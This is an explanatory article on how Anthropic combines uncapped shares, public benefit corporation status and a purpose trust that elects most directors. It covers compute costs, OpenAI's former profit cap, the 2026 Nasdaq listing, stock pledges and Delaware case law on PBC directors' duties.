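# Public benefit corporations controlled by a purpose trust: uncapped shares combined with a safety mission

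## How outside investment puts a safety mission at risk

A public benefit corporation (PBC) controlled by a purpose trust is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit against the stockholders' financial interests. A small body of trustees with no money in the company elects most of those directors. This structure is meant to let the company raise very large sums from ordinary investors without letting them decide what to do when safety and profit conflict. The main example is Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the AI model Claude, whose shares have traded on the Nasdaq stock exchange since 19 November 2026.

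### Shares, boards and charters

A share is a claim on a company's profits. Someone who owns 1% of the shares gets 1% of any dividend, and 1% of the price if someone buys the whole company. In a fast-growing company, stockholders gain mostly by selling their shares later for more than they paid. A share usually also carries a vote, and stockholders' most important vote is for the board of directors.

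The board chooses and oversees the chief executive, who runs the company from day to day and hires everyone else. The board itself makes only a few large decisions, such as whether to sell the company. A stockholder who can elect and remove most of the directors therefore does not need to give orders, because the directors know that the stockholder can replace them, and the chief executive knows that the directors can appoint someone else. This control is slow and rather blunt, but nobody inside the company can overrule it.

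Who holds that power depends on the charter, or certificate of incorporation, the public document that sets out a company's purpose, classes of share and voting rules. The whole design depends on a company being able to issue one class of share with a claim on profits but no vote, and another with a vote but no claim on profits. The statement of purpose can be short. Willison (2026) read copies of Anthropic's charters that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from the state of Delaware. The 2021 version commits the company to developing advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions, up to 2024, replace that phrase with "for the long term benefit of humanity".

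In an ordinary company, directors answer to the stockholders. When Anthropic announced its trust in 2023, it said that only stockholders can elect directors, remove them or sue them for failing in their duties, and that companies often pay directors in shares, so directors gain when stockholders do. Lawyers disagree about how far such directors may look after anyone else. Anthropic took no side, but argued that these arrangements give directors strong reasons to put stockholders' financial interests first, even if the law allows them to do otherwise.

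Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News. According to Gadinis, Musk's offer was so far above the advisers' estimate of Twitter's worth that the directors would have breached their duties to stockholders by turning it down, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to police a forum for public debate.

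### A six-month delay

Suppose a company has trained a new AI model and can either release it now or test it for another six months. Waiting costs $10 billion in lost profit. (All the numbers here are invented.) The extra testing lowers the chance of a disaster from 3% to 1%, and the disaster would do $1 trillion of damage, nearly all of it to people who have no dealings with the company. Lowering the chance of a $1 trillion loss by two percentage points is worth $20 billion on average, so the delay is worth it for society as a whole.

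If the company would bear 5% of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, the delay would save its investors $1 billion on average but cost them $10 billion. More generally, let C be the cost of the delay, d the fall in the probability of disaster, H the harm and s the fraction of the harm that lands on the company. Society gains from waiting when d × H is greater than C, but investors gain only when s × d × H is greater than C, which in this example would require s to be above one half. For a harm larger than the company's value, s has to be less than one, because stockholders can lose no more than their shares are worth.

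Investors who elect the board therefore have a reason to refuse the delay and to replace directors who insist on it. Even investors who aren't reckless and agree with every number above may vote that way.

In 2024, Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, described to Time the choice between releasing a finished model sooner and testing it for longer. Having the best model on the market for longer brings a clear economic advantage, but more time for testing can make safety researchers more confident that releasing the model is safe. Israel called the two "at least theoretically in tension".

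Economists call a harm or benefit to people outside a transaction an externality, and factory pollution is the usual example. Anthropic built its case for unusual governance on this idea. Customers, workers and suppliers can negotiate terms that account for how a deal affects them, but the general public has no contract with the company and nothing to bargain with. The larger the externalities, the less reason there is to expect a board that answers only to stockholders to serve the public. Anthropic expects the externalities of AI to be unusually large. In its 2026 prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, it warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society" if developers handle it irresponsibly. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) singled out this passage.

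People disagree about how often the conflict arises. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), the lawyers who designed the trust, reported in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the founders believed safety and commercial success go hand in hand. Anthropic likewise maintained that public benefit and stockholder returns do not clash in most day-to-day decisions and often reinforce each other, and that it needed special governance mainly for extreme events. This is partly right, because a business that relies on a model for important work will pay more for one it can trust. In those cases s is high, and investors' calculations lead to the same choice as everyone else's. But this holds only while safety is profitable, and the six-month delay slows growth. Lucas Wyland Walter, a software entrepreneur, stated the investors' condition in Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing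 Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), saying that Anthropic will have to show that safety is "part of its business advantage and not a reason for slower growth".

### Why an AI developer cannot avoid investors

A company could avoid the problem by never selling shares to outsiders. This is hardly possible for a developer of the most capable AI models, because compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run the models) is so expensive.

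Anthropic raised $141.1 billion between its founding and 30 June 2026 (Mint, *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*). On 2 November, the company put its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Eight days later it raised the figure to $900.9 billion. It owes $70.7 billion of that in the year to September 2027 and expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest by 2045 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*).

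Anthropic has spent little of the money it has raised. At the end of June, it still held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, together more than 90% of the total. A sceptic might therefore ask why it needed outside investors.

Anthropic has to sign contracts for capacity before it knows whether its revenue will cover them. After the first year's $70.7 billion, about $381 billion of the $451.6 billion remains for the 39 months to the end of 2030, or roughly $117 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, a rate of $68 billion a year. Revenue had grown twelvefold in a year, so it may well catch up. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the DealBook Summit in December 2025 that a developer must arrange capacity years before it can tell how much revenue the capacity will bring in. A developer that orders too little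 loses customers to competitors, and one that orders too much may be unable to pay. Investors' money provides the reserve that makes commitments this large believable.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and used less than a third of it to serve customers, according to calculations from the prospectus in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Most of the rest went into training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Serving customers cost $2.4 billion, against revenue of $16.3 billion. A developer that only sold its existing models could probably support itself from sales, at least until rivals overtook it. Anthropic's founders rejected that course from the start. According to Morley and colleagues, they argued that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and in the market. Anthropic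 adds that useful safety research requires frontier models, meaning the most capable ones of the day. Anyone who accepts this argument also has to accept outside investment. The argument is also convenient for a company that wants to grow, since it can justify nearly every commercial step as a step for safety.

Borrowing is the obvious alternative to selling shares because lenders do not elect directors, but it would still put pressure on the company, which would owe interest on the agreed date even if the safety team had asked for another six months. Amodei told CNBC on the day of the listing that Anthropic would like to use debt at some point and hopes to reach an investment-grade credit rating. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, put the rating of its bonds at BB+, one notch below investment grade.

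The compute contracts have the same effect, so the pressure does not come only from stockholders' votes. Under some of them, Anthropic may have to pay even for capacity it leaves idle. In the example, each such contract raises C, because Anthropic has to keep paying while the model is in testing. Some of the suppliers are also part-owners. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* names Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and the chipmakers AMD and Broadcom among the companies with large contracts, and all five either owned a stake before the listing or bought one alongside it. Changing who elects the board does not reduce these bills and at most changes who decides whether to bear them.

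### The design and two tests

Anthropic's answer has three parts:

- Investors hold uncapped shares, which give them their full proportional part of the company's value however large it grows, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, from 2019 to 2025 stopped an investor's return at a fixed multiple.
- The company is a PBC, so its directors must balance stockholders' money against the public benefit named in the charter and the interests of the people the company affects.
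- A purpose trust, which exists to carry out a stated purpose and has no named people as beneficiaries, elects a majority of the directors through a special share with no claim on profits.

Anthropic was a public benefit corporation from the beginning but decided that this status was not enough. It permits directors to put safety ahead of returns, but if stockholders choose all the directors, they can choose people who never will. Under the trust, most directors are instead chosen by trustees, who do not lose money when a release is delayed.

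Investors get conventional returns if their shares carry the same uncapped claim on the company's value as shares in any other company, and if they can sell them freely. Even then, the design may cost them money. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests and lower the value of the shares it sells to the public, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported in September 2026.

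Outsiders can judge whether the trust constrains the company only from cases where safety costs money. If a safe choice also pleases customers, a conventional board would have made it too, so it isn't evidence of the trust's influence. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

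The two tests conflict. When a company gives up money for safety, its stockholders get less, so a structure that never cost investors anything would not constrain the company. The design can pass both tests only if costly safety decisions are rare, or if investors expected them and paid less for their shares.

### Anthropic from 2021 to 2026

- 2021: Seven former OpenAI employees found Anthropic as a Delaware PBC. The investment documents for its Series A, its first large funding round, provide for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that is to elect its first director in 2023.
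- 2023: Lawyers rework the committee into the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At the close of the Series C round, Anthropic amends its charter to create the Class T stock, through which the trustees elect directors.
- May 2024: Anthropic announces the first director elected by the Trust, Jay Kreps, chief executive of the data company Confluent.
- April 2026: The Trust appoints Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. With this appointment, Anthropic announces, directors chosen by the Trust make up a majority of the board.
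- October 2026: Anthropic publishes its prospectus. The share structure in it has an element that the 2023 design lacked, a single share that gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters.
- 19 November 2026: Trading begins on Nasdaq. Anthropic and some existing holders have sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, for $81.3 billion, and The Tech Portal puts the total at $107.3 billion with a private sale to business partners. The first trade is at $111.50, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

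## Uncapped shares and what investors get from them

Anthropic sells uncapped shares. OpenAI needed outside money for much the same reason as Anthropic, but it initially capped investors' returns and removed the cap after six years.

### OpenAI's capped profit

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. Griffin (2025), in *Who should control AI?*, writes that three years later it had raised only $137 million. OpenAI expected to need billions for computing and staff, so in March 2019 it set up a for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit's control. OpenAI (2019) said it knew of no existing legal structure that struck the right balance between raising capital and serving its mission, and called the new one a "capped-profit" company.

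Each investor agreed in advance with OpenAI on a cap on returns. For the first round, whose backers included Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, the cap was 100 times the investment, and anything above it belonged to the nonprofit. Employees' stakes were also capped. OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff, and it wanted most of that value to benefit everyone.

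OpenAI's investors did not all have the same cap. The company expected to set lower multiples in later rounds, as the risk fell, and Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the first round. The caps may also have changed over time. The forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, citing The Information and The Economist, reported that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a 100-fold cap would exceed 200-fold after four years and 600-fold after ten.

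In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn the partnership into a PBC with ordinary shares. It said investors wanted to back it but, at the scale of capital it now needed, required conventional equity. SoftBank, which led a $40 billion round in 2025, could cut its contribution if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control, but it still removed the cap, Griffin reports. It completed the conversion in October 2025, according to Fortune (2026). The nonprofit gave up its claim on everything above the caps and became a large stockholder instead.

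### The same $10 million with and without a cap

Suppose an investor puts $10 million into a company worth $1 billion and gets 1% of it. (TechCrunch used the same sum in 2019 to explain OpenAI's cap, which would come into play once the $10 million had returned $1 billion.) If the company issues no more shares, the investor's stake is worth the following:

| Value of the company | Uncapped stake | Stake with a 100-fold cap | Excess for the nonprofit |
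|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million | none |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | none |
| $500 billion | $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| $2 trillion | $20 billion | $1 billion | $19 billion |

An investor who pays I for a fraction a of a company, with returns capped at k times the investment, receives the smaller of a × V and k × I when the company is worth V. The cap limits the payout once V exceeds k × I / a, which is k times the company's value on the day of the investment.

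In practice the threshold is higher, because a growing company keeps issuing shares, which reduces earlier holders' fraction of the company (dilution). If later rounds cut the investor's 1% to 0.5%, the investor does not reach the cap until the company is worth $200 billion. A company's valuation can therefore rise far more than 100-fold while its first investors are still below a 100-fold return. The share price is the right measure of their return because it already accounts for dilution.

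### Would a cap have bound Anthropic's first investors?

Anthropic closed its Series A in May 2021. Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024), which draws on corporate filings, puts the price at $2.5656 a share. Forge, a marketplace for private companies' shares, lists the later prices on its *Anthropic stock* page.

| Round | Price per share | Valuation after the round | Multiple of the Series A price |
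|---|---|---|---|
| Series C, May 2023 | $11.23 | $4.55 billion | 4 |
| Series E, March 2025 | $56.09 | $61.5 billion | 22 |
| Series F, September 2025 | $140.97 | $183 billion | 55 |
| Series G, February 2026 | $259.14 | $380 billion | 101 |
| Series H, May 2026 | $589.01 | $965 billion | 230 |

Dilution has a large effect. Between Series C and Series H, the valuation rose 212-fold but the share price rose only 52-fold, because the number of shares roughly quadrupled.

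A 100-fold cap would first have limited Series A investors' returns in February 2026, when their shares were worth slightly more than 100 times what they had paid. By May, a $10 million investment in Series A shares was worth about $2.3 billion, compared with $1 billion under the cap. If Anthropic sold all the Series A shares it had authorised, the round raised about $125 million, and those shares were worth $28.6 billion at the May price. The cap would have left investors with $12.5 billion and sent the other $16.1 billion to a nonprofit.

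That is a lot of money for a charity but only 1.7% of what Anthropic was worth. Later investors would have kept all their gains, since even Series B and C shares were worth only 52 times what investors had paid. To collect more, Anthropic would have needed lower caps on later rounds, as OpenAI planned. A 20-fold cap on Series B and C would have yielded another $46 billion.

The listing price of $83 does not belong in this table because Anthropic evidently split its shares before the listing. The implied number of shares rose from about 1.6 billion ($965 billion at $589.01 a share) to about 13 billion ($1.1 trillion at $83 a share).

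### What investors paid

The private investors bought on standard venture-capital terms. Forge lists a liquidation preference of 1.0 for the rounds from 2023 to 2026. If the company sold for a low price, these investors would get their money back before holders of common stock got anything. If it sold for a high price, they could convert each share into one common share and take their full proportion of the price, because these terms don't cap their gain.

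Investors did not get control, since the Trust was to elect most of the directors. Even so, Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026, when it raised $65 billion in a single round (Fiegerman, 2026, *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion*).

Public investors got even less influence, because the founders' single share outvotes all the Class A shares combined on most matters. Demand was still strong enough for Anthropic to add about 155 million shares to the offering and price it at $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 range it had set eight days earlier. It raised a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. At $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion counting only the shares then outstanding, or about $1.5 trillion fully diluted, which includes shares people have a right to receive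 later. The Tech Portal, which gives these figures, adds that people were discussing a $2 trillion valuation in early October.

The shares closed their first day at just over $97, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price*. They fell below the offer price within four trading days, according to finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy at $121?* (2026), and touched $73.85 on 25 November. On 4 December they closed at $126, valuing the company at about $1.66 trillion, according to the German stock-market report *Anthropic Aktie* (2026).

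### Why the price does not measure a governance discount

Investors are plainly willing to buy these shares, but nobody knows what they would have paid for the same company with an ordinary board. The governance discount is the difference between that price and what they actually pay. Axios, in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), expected that PBC status could lead some investors to discount the stock. They may well have done so and still bought it because they expected enormous growth. Scarcity may also have encouraged them to buy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in the week of the listing that demand for AI shares far outstripped supply.

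A discount of ordinary size could not be detected in the share price, because analysts disagree too much about what the business is worth. If the discount were 10%, then without it the shares would have closed at $140 on 4 December instead of $126. The price targets in MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%* include $90 from HSBC and $181.90 from Singular Research.

Single-day price moves also don't show clearly how investors view the safety mission. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next large model by six weeks for safety reasons, and the shares rose 15.9%. The rise may have had other causes, since *Anthropic Aktie* also reports that the shares joined MSCI's global indices, which obliges index funds to buy them, and that an analyst at GF Securities forecast strong revenue growth.

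A real test would change a company's governance while its business stayed the same. One such test would compare how the share prices of a listed company and its competitors move in the few days after the company converts to a PBC without warning. Boston 25 News mentions Veeva Systems, a software company that went public with a conventional structure in 2013 and converted in 2021. For Anthropic, an unexpected change in the Trust's powers would give a more direct test. Comparing voting and non-voting shares in the same company would measure only the value of a vote, because the mission affects both kinds of share equally. OpenAI's listing, planned for 2027, won't provide a conventional company for comparison either, since OpenAI is also a PBC under a mission-based controller.

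### Do venture investors avoid PBCs?

Dorff, Hicks and Solomon (2021), in *The Future or Fancy?*, studied how ordinary PBCs raise money. They identified 295 PBCs on Delaware's list that had received investment between 2013 and 2019, in 707 funding rounds totaling more than $2.5 billion. Most of the money came from investors without a social purpose of their own. Nine of the ten investors involved in the largest rounds were conventional profit-seeking firms, including Google Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz.

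The PBCs' rounds were smaller, though. Dorff and his co-authors compared them with nearly 22,000 investments the same investors had made in other companies. The median round was $2 million for PBCs and $2.9 million for the other companies. The medians differed little at the seed stage, but in later-stage venture rounds they were $5 million for PBCs and $21 million for the others. In a regression that controlled for stage, age, industry and year, companies with larger rounds were still less likely to be PBCs.

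Smaller rounds don't necessarily mean lower prices. The size of a round is the amount of money raised, and the price depends on how much of the company the investor gets for it. A PBC that raises $5 million for 10% of its shares has the same valuation as a company that raises $20 million for 40%. The smaller rounds might reflect caution, as Dorff and colleagues suggest, or companies that needed less money. The comparison also leaves out investors who had never backed a PBC, so it doesn't measure how many avoid PBCs altogether.

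Anthropic's funding rounds are far larger than any in this sample, where the largest was $300 million, raised by the insurer Lemonade. But the paper's reasons why conventional venture firms might accept the PBC form fit Anthropic rather well. Venture funds depend on a few huge successes to make up for many failures, and there are too few such companies for the money available to invest in them. A fund that finds one may accept a legal structure it dislikes, much as it accepts a smaller stake or weaker protections. Dorff and his co-authors conclude that PBC status is a secondary consideration for investors.

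The study also notes that stockholders in a PBC have the same powers as in any other corporation, which reassures investors that the company will not take its mission too far. Anthropic's trust removes much of that reassurance. The study is therefore better evidence about PBCs in general than about PBCs combined with a purpose trust, for which investors could reasonably demand a larger discount.

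### The case for a cap

One of the two serious arguments against uncapped shares is about fairness. OpenAI argued in 2019 that if AI produces more wealth than any company has before, a handful of early investors should not own it. A cap reduces investors' returns only when gains are extreme, and the excess goes to others.

The other argument for a cap is that investors who have reached it would gain nothing from racing and could lose a great deal. Suppose the investor holds 1% of a company now worth $100 billion, and a hasty release would have a 10% chance of making the company worth $2 trillion and a 90% chance of ruining it. If the stake is uncapped, the release raises its average value from $1 billion to $2 billion, so the investor wants the release. If the stake has reached a 100-fold cap, the release lowers its average value from $1 billion to $100 million.

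This works only near the cap. When the company is worth $1 billion, a 10% chance of $20 billion attracts both kinds of investor equally, because neither outcome comes near 100 times the investment. Griffin reports that after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, people inside the company worried that its structure still rewarded risky, profit-driven releases until the cap was reached. A 100-fold cap would not have changed any investor's incentives much during Anthropic's first five years.

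Defenders of uncapped shares reply that a cap makes it harder to raise money. How much harder depends on how much of a company's expected value comes from extreme outcomes. As a hypothetical example, suppose investors think a start-up has a 90% chance of failing, a 9% chance of being worth $20 billion and a 1% chance of being worth $2 trillion. A 1% stake bought for $10 million is then worth $218 million on average without a cap, but only $28 million if returns are capped at 100 times the investment, or $1 billion. A larger stake for the same $10 million could not make up the difference, because a 10% chance of receiving at most $1 billion is worth at most $100 million on average.

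Caps pose a different problem in later rounds. For someone who invested at a valuation of $380 billion, a 100-fold cap would not limit returns until Anthropic was worth $38 trillion, or more if their shares were diluted. A twofold cap would have limited returns after about three months, because Anthropic's share price more than doubled between February and May 2026. It is hard to see why investors would have put in $30 billion on those terms when they could buy uncapped shares elsewhere. A company that needs most of its money late, at high valuations, probably cannot have both caps that limit returns and very large rounds.

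Anthropic's design also makes outside investors' appetite for risk less important, because the Trust chooses most of the directors. This argument does not apply to the founders and staff, who make the daily decisions and hold uncapped shares themselves.

### The stock and wealth pledges

If the aim is only to share the gains, a company can leave its shares uncapped and give some away. On 18 October 2026 Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that the board may add another 2% for every 50% the company's value rises above a baseline Anthropic has yet to disclose. The money could go to nonprofits, to payments for particular groups, or to dealing with AI's effect on jobs, but not to lobbying or political giving.

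The seven founders have separately promised to donate 80% of their wealth (some reports say 80% of their equity), and Anthropic matches shares that employees pledge to charity. About half the staff take part, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Anthropic estimates that the fund and these pledges together amount to roughly 20% of its shares, with about three-quarters of that coming from the founders' promise and the employee scheme.

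The 5% was worth about $48 billion at the May valuation, according to an estimate in the Swedish report *Anthropic ger bort fem procent* from Dagens PS. That is three times what a 100-fold cap on the Series A would have yielded at the same date. The 5% also costs investors little. In October, Anthropic had not made clear whether it would issue new shares for the fund. If it does, an investor's 1% stake becomes 0.95%, and in a $2 trillion company the original $10 million investment is worth $19 billion instead of $20 billion.

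If the 50% steps compound and the board takes every one, a tenfold rise in the company's value would raise the fund's holding to 15% of the shares. The public's portion would then grow with the company's success, somewhat as it would under a cap, but much less steeply.

The additional 2% steps are not binding, because the board decides on each one. The founders' 80% is a personal promise, and reports of it don't mention a deadline or anyone who could enforce it. The initial 5% is a firmer corporate commitment, but The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund* noted that it still needed stockholders' approval, and Anthropic had not yet settled how the fund would be governed.

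Even with that approval, Anthropic would own the fund outright. Putting shares into it moves them within the company, and the public receives nothing until the fund gives something away. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the fund's shares will carry no vote, so at least management cannot use them to increase its control of the company. OpenAI's nonprofit had a stronger position under the old structure because it was a separate legal entity and investors had signed contracts that gave it everything above their caps.

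The pledges also don't reduce the motive to race. An investor whose returns have reached a cap gains nothing from further growth, but a donor who has promised 80% of a fortune can give away twice as much if the company doubles in value, and so can the fund. Someone who wants to do a lot of good with the money may want growth more than someone who only wants to be rich.

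## What a public benefit corporation requires of its directors

Anthropic's investors hold uncapped shares, but its directors may lawfully choose to make less money for them than they could. The public benefit corporation (PBC) form, which Delaware created in 2013 and loosened in 2020, allows this. *Public Benefit Corporations*, sections 361 to 368 of the Delaware Code, contains the special rules. Otherwise, a PBC follows the same law as any other Delaware corporation.

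### The stated benefit and the balancing duty

Every PBC must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. Almost anything qualifies, because the statute defines a public benefit as any positive effect, or reduction of a negative one, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. Anthropic's charter of 7 May 2026 states its public benefit as "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity", according to CNA's *Explainer-What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* (2026).

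That wording rules out very little. A board could delay a model's release because responsible development requires more tests, or release it immediately because it might help researchers cure a disease sooner. Boston 25 News points out that a mission is much harder to measure than profit, and Sarah Kreps of Cornell doubts that people immersed in Silicon Valley would ask the right questions about it.

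Fisch and Solomon (2021), in *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation*, read the charters of 14 Delaware PBCs, including the four then listed on a stock exchange, and judged most of their statements of public benefit too vague to have legal effect. The insurer Lemonade, for example, wanted to become "the world's most loved insurance company" but did not specify by whom. Anthropic's statement is clearer about who should benefit, since it names humanity, but humanity includes people who want opposite things from AI.

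The directors must then balance this benefit against the stockholders' financial interests and the best interests of the people the company's conduct materially affects. The statute doesn't rank or weight these interests. Yosifon (2025) argues in *Director Primacy to the Hilt in the Public Benefit Corporation* that to "balance" them, directors must make an ethical judgement rather than a calculation. A board may therefore give more weight to revenue one year and to safety the next. Delaware law doesn't oblige a PBC's board to choose the six-month delay just because society would gain from it on average.

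Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may also help workers, customers or the public, but only as far as this serves the stockholders' financial interests. This limit matters less in daily business, because under the business judgement rule courts do not second-guess a decision by informed directors who have no personal interest in it. If an ordinary board delayed a model and explained that a safer product would earn more in the long run, a court would probably not intervene. In the example, however, the delay saves investors $1 billion on average and costs them $10 billion, so this explanation would be untrue, whereas a PBC's board could give its real reason for the delay.

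A PBC must also give its stockholders a statement on its mission at least once every two years. The statement covers the objectives the board has set, how the board measures progress, the facts about that progress and how well the company has done. The board thus chooses the objectives and judges its own success. The law does not require an independent audit, and the company need not publish the statement unless its charter or bylaws require it.

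### Selling the company

The two kinds of company differ most when someone offers to buy them. Since a 1986 case known as *Revlon*, directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company have had to seek the best value reasonably available for its stockholders. Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter, whose directors he thinks could not refuse Elon Musk's very high offer. Strictly, the duty applies only once directors are selling control, and a board that wants to keep its company independent has somewhat more room to refuse. But it still has to justify the refusal by what stockholders stand to gain, which is difficult when the offer is that high.

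If Twitter had been a PBC, its directors could have weighed the high price against the sale's effect on users and on whatever public benefit the charter named. They could have refused Musk because they thought he would run Twitter badly, or decided that the money outweighed this concern and sold.

Until July 2026 this was only a reading of the statute, because no Delaware court had ruled on the duties of a PBC's directors. The first decision, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends international students money to attend American universities. The law firm Gibson Dunn describes the case in *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026). Early in 2025 MPower was running out of cash, and its debt agreements required it to hold at least $17 million on 31 January. Two investment funds that held 25.5% of its common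 stock and about $109 million of its debt offered new money. In return, they wanted the right to convert the old debt into shares at $2.25 each, about a seventh of the price in MPower's 2021 funding round.

Full conversion would have raised the funds' stake in MPower to about 85% and reduced another shareholder's 10% stake to about 2%. Holders of more than half the stock objected and demanded a vote. The company's lawyers and chief executive also recommended a vote, but the company never held one. A committee of three independent directors looked for other offers and then approved the deal.

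Stockholders with about 30% of the shares sued, and Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed the case on 29 July 2026. He held that the duty to put price first in a sale cannot bind directors when the statute requires them to balance price against other interests. He did not decide whether a court should still examine such a sale more closely than an everyday decision, by asking whether the directors' balancing was reasonable.

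Gibson Dunn warns against reading too much into the ruling. Cook decided it on the complaint alone, and the plaintiffs had conceded important points, including that the three directors were independent. A higher court could also disagree.

The ruling protects a board that turns down a high bid for the sake of its mission, but also one that merely makes a poor bargain. Nobody in the MPower case had to show that the deal made students better off.

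### Who can take the directors to court

Only stockholders can sue over the balancing duty. Under Section 365, directors owe no duty under the PBC rules to the people the company affects or to those its stated benefit is supposed to help. Anthropic's charter names humanity as the beneficiary, but a member of the public cannot sue the directors for neglecting humanity's interests. Someone injured by a product may still have a claim against the company under other laws, as with any business.

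In an ordinary company, a stockholder with a single share can bring a derivative suit, which is a suit against the directors on the company's behalf. In a public benefit corporation, stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty only if they together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough, even if they make up less than 2%.

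Yosifon calls this a significant restriction, and for an unlisted company it is. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 2% of the company was worth about $19 billion, so only its biggest stockholders, or a large group of smaller ones, could have sued. Since the listing, $2 million of stock has been enough to sue. That is about 24,100 shares at the offer price of $83, or about 15,900 at the closing price of $126 on 4 December. Going public cut the amount needed by a factor of nearly 10,000. A rich individual or a campaign group could now afford a large enough stake, and would still own the shares after the case.

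The Trust probably could not bring such a suit alone. It votes through one share that it cannot sell and that has no economic rights, so the share probably would not count as $2 million of stock. The trustees have to rely on their power to choose directors.

### Why a suit would be hard to win

Suppose stockholders with 24,100 shares sue because the board released a model without the extra six months of testing. Under the statute's safe harbour, directors are treated as having met their duties if they were informed and disinterested and their decision was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". In the MPower case, Cook required the plaintiffs to set out facts from which a court could infer that the directors had failed to meet one of these conditions.

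Under section 365, owning stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in balancing decisions, unless it would also do so in an ordinary company. A director whose wealth depends on Anthropic's share price can therefore usually vote for an early release, though the plaintiffs might argue that directors who gain from the release are not disinterested.

The plaintiffs might do better by arguing that the board did not know enough. A board that approved the release without asking for the safety results would run some risk of losing. A board properly briefed on the 3% risk, what would be lost by waiting and the likely effect of more tests would probably win. The plaintiffs might also need to show that the board had failed to inform itself about all three interests. MPower's stockholders challenged only the search for better offers, which concerned their own money, and Cook suggested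 that this would not be enough even under the stricter kind of review.

The remaining test is very easy for directors to pass. Cook interpreted it as a ban on waste, which means giving something away for nothing. MPower received cash that it badly needed. An AI developer that releases a model receives revenue, so even a reckless release would rarely count as waste.

Winning a suit over the balancing duty might not bring damages either. A Delaware company's charter can free directors from paying damages for careless decisions, though not for bad faith or disloyalty. Under Section 365, a failure to balance counts as neither for this purpose if the director has no conflict of interest and the charter doesn't say otherwise. Yosifon sees a larger loss of accountability. In ordinary companies, stockholders' more promising lawsuits often accuse directors of not making a good-faith effort to oversee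 the company's central risks. A PBC's directors may escape such claims when the oversight concerns the balancing duty, and at an AI developer that could include oversight of safety.

Few investors would want to bring the case anyway. They would pay lawyers to make their own company earn less, and most of the benefit would go to strangers. Fisch and Solomon add that institutions such as pension funds are unlikely plaintiffs because they have duties to their own investors. A campaign group would have a better motive, and it might learn something even if it lost. Stockholders can ask to inspect a company's records before they sue, and Cook twice remarked that MPower's stockholders could have done so. Minutes showing that a board never discussed safety would embarrass a company whether or not the stockholders won in court.

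### Delay and release are both lawful

The same statute therefore protects directors whichever way they decide the six-month question. If Anthropic's directors considered the figures in that example and voted to wait, an investor who sued over the lost profit would lose, provided the directors were informed, had no personal conflict and had a sensible reason. According to CNA, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that the law shields directors who make informed, disinterested decisions after considering all three interests, and that the board might not settle conflicts in the stockholders' favour.

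Suppose the directors hear the same numbers but vote to release, reasoning that the revenue will pay for safety research, that users will benefit and that a less careful competitor would otherwise take the market. A stockholder who cares about safety and sues would also lose, because the directors were just as informed and just as free of conflicts, and a court would not ask whether the benefits justified $20 billion of expected harm.

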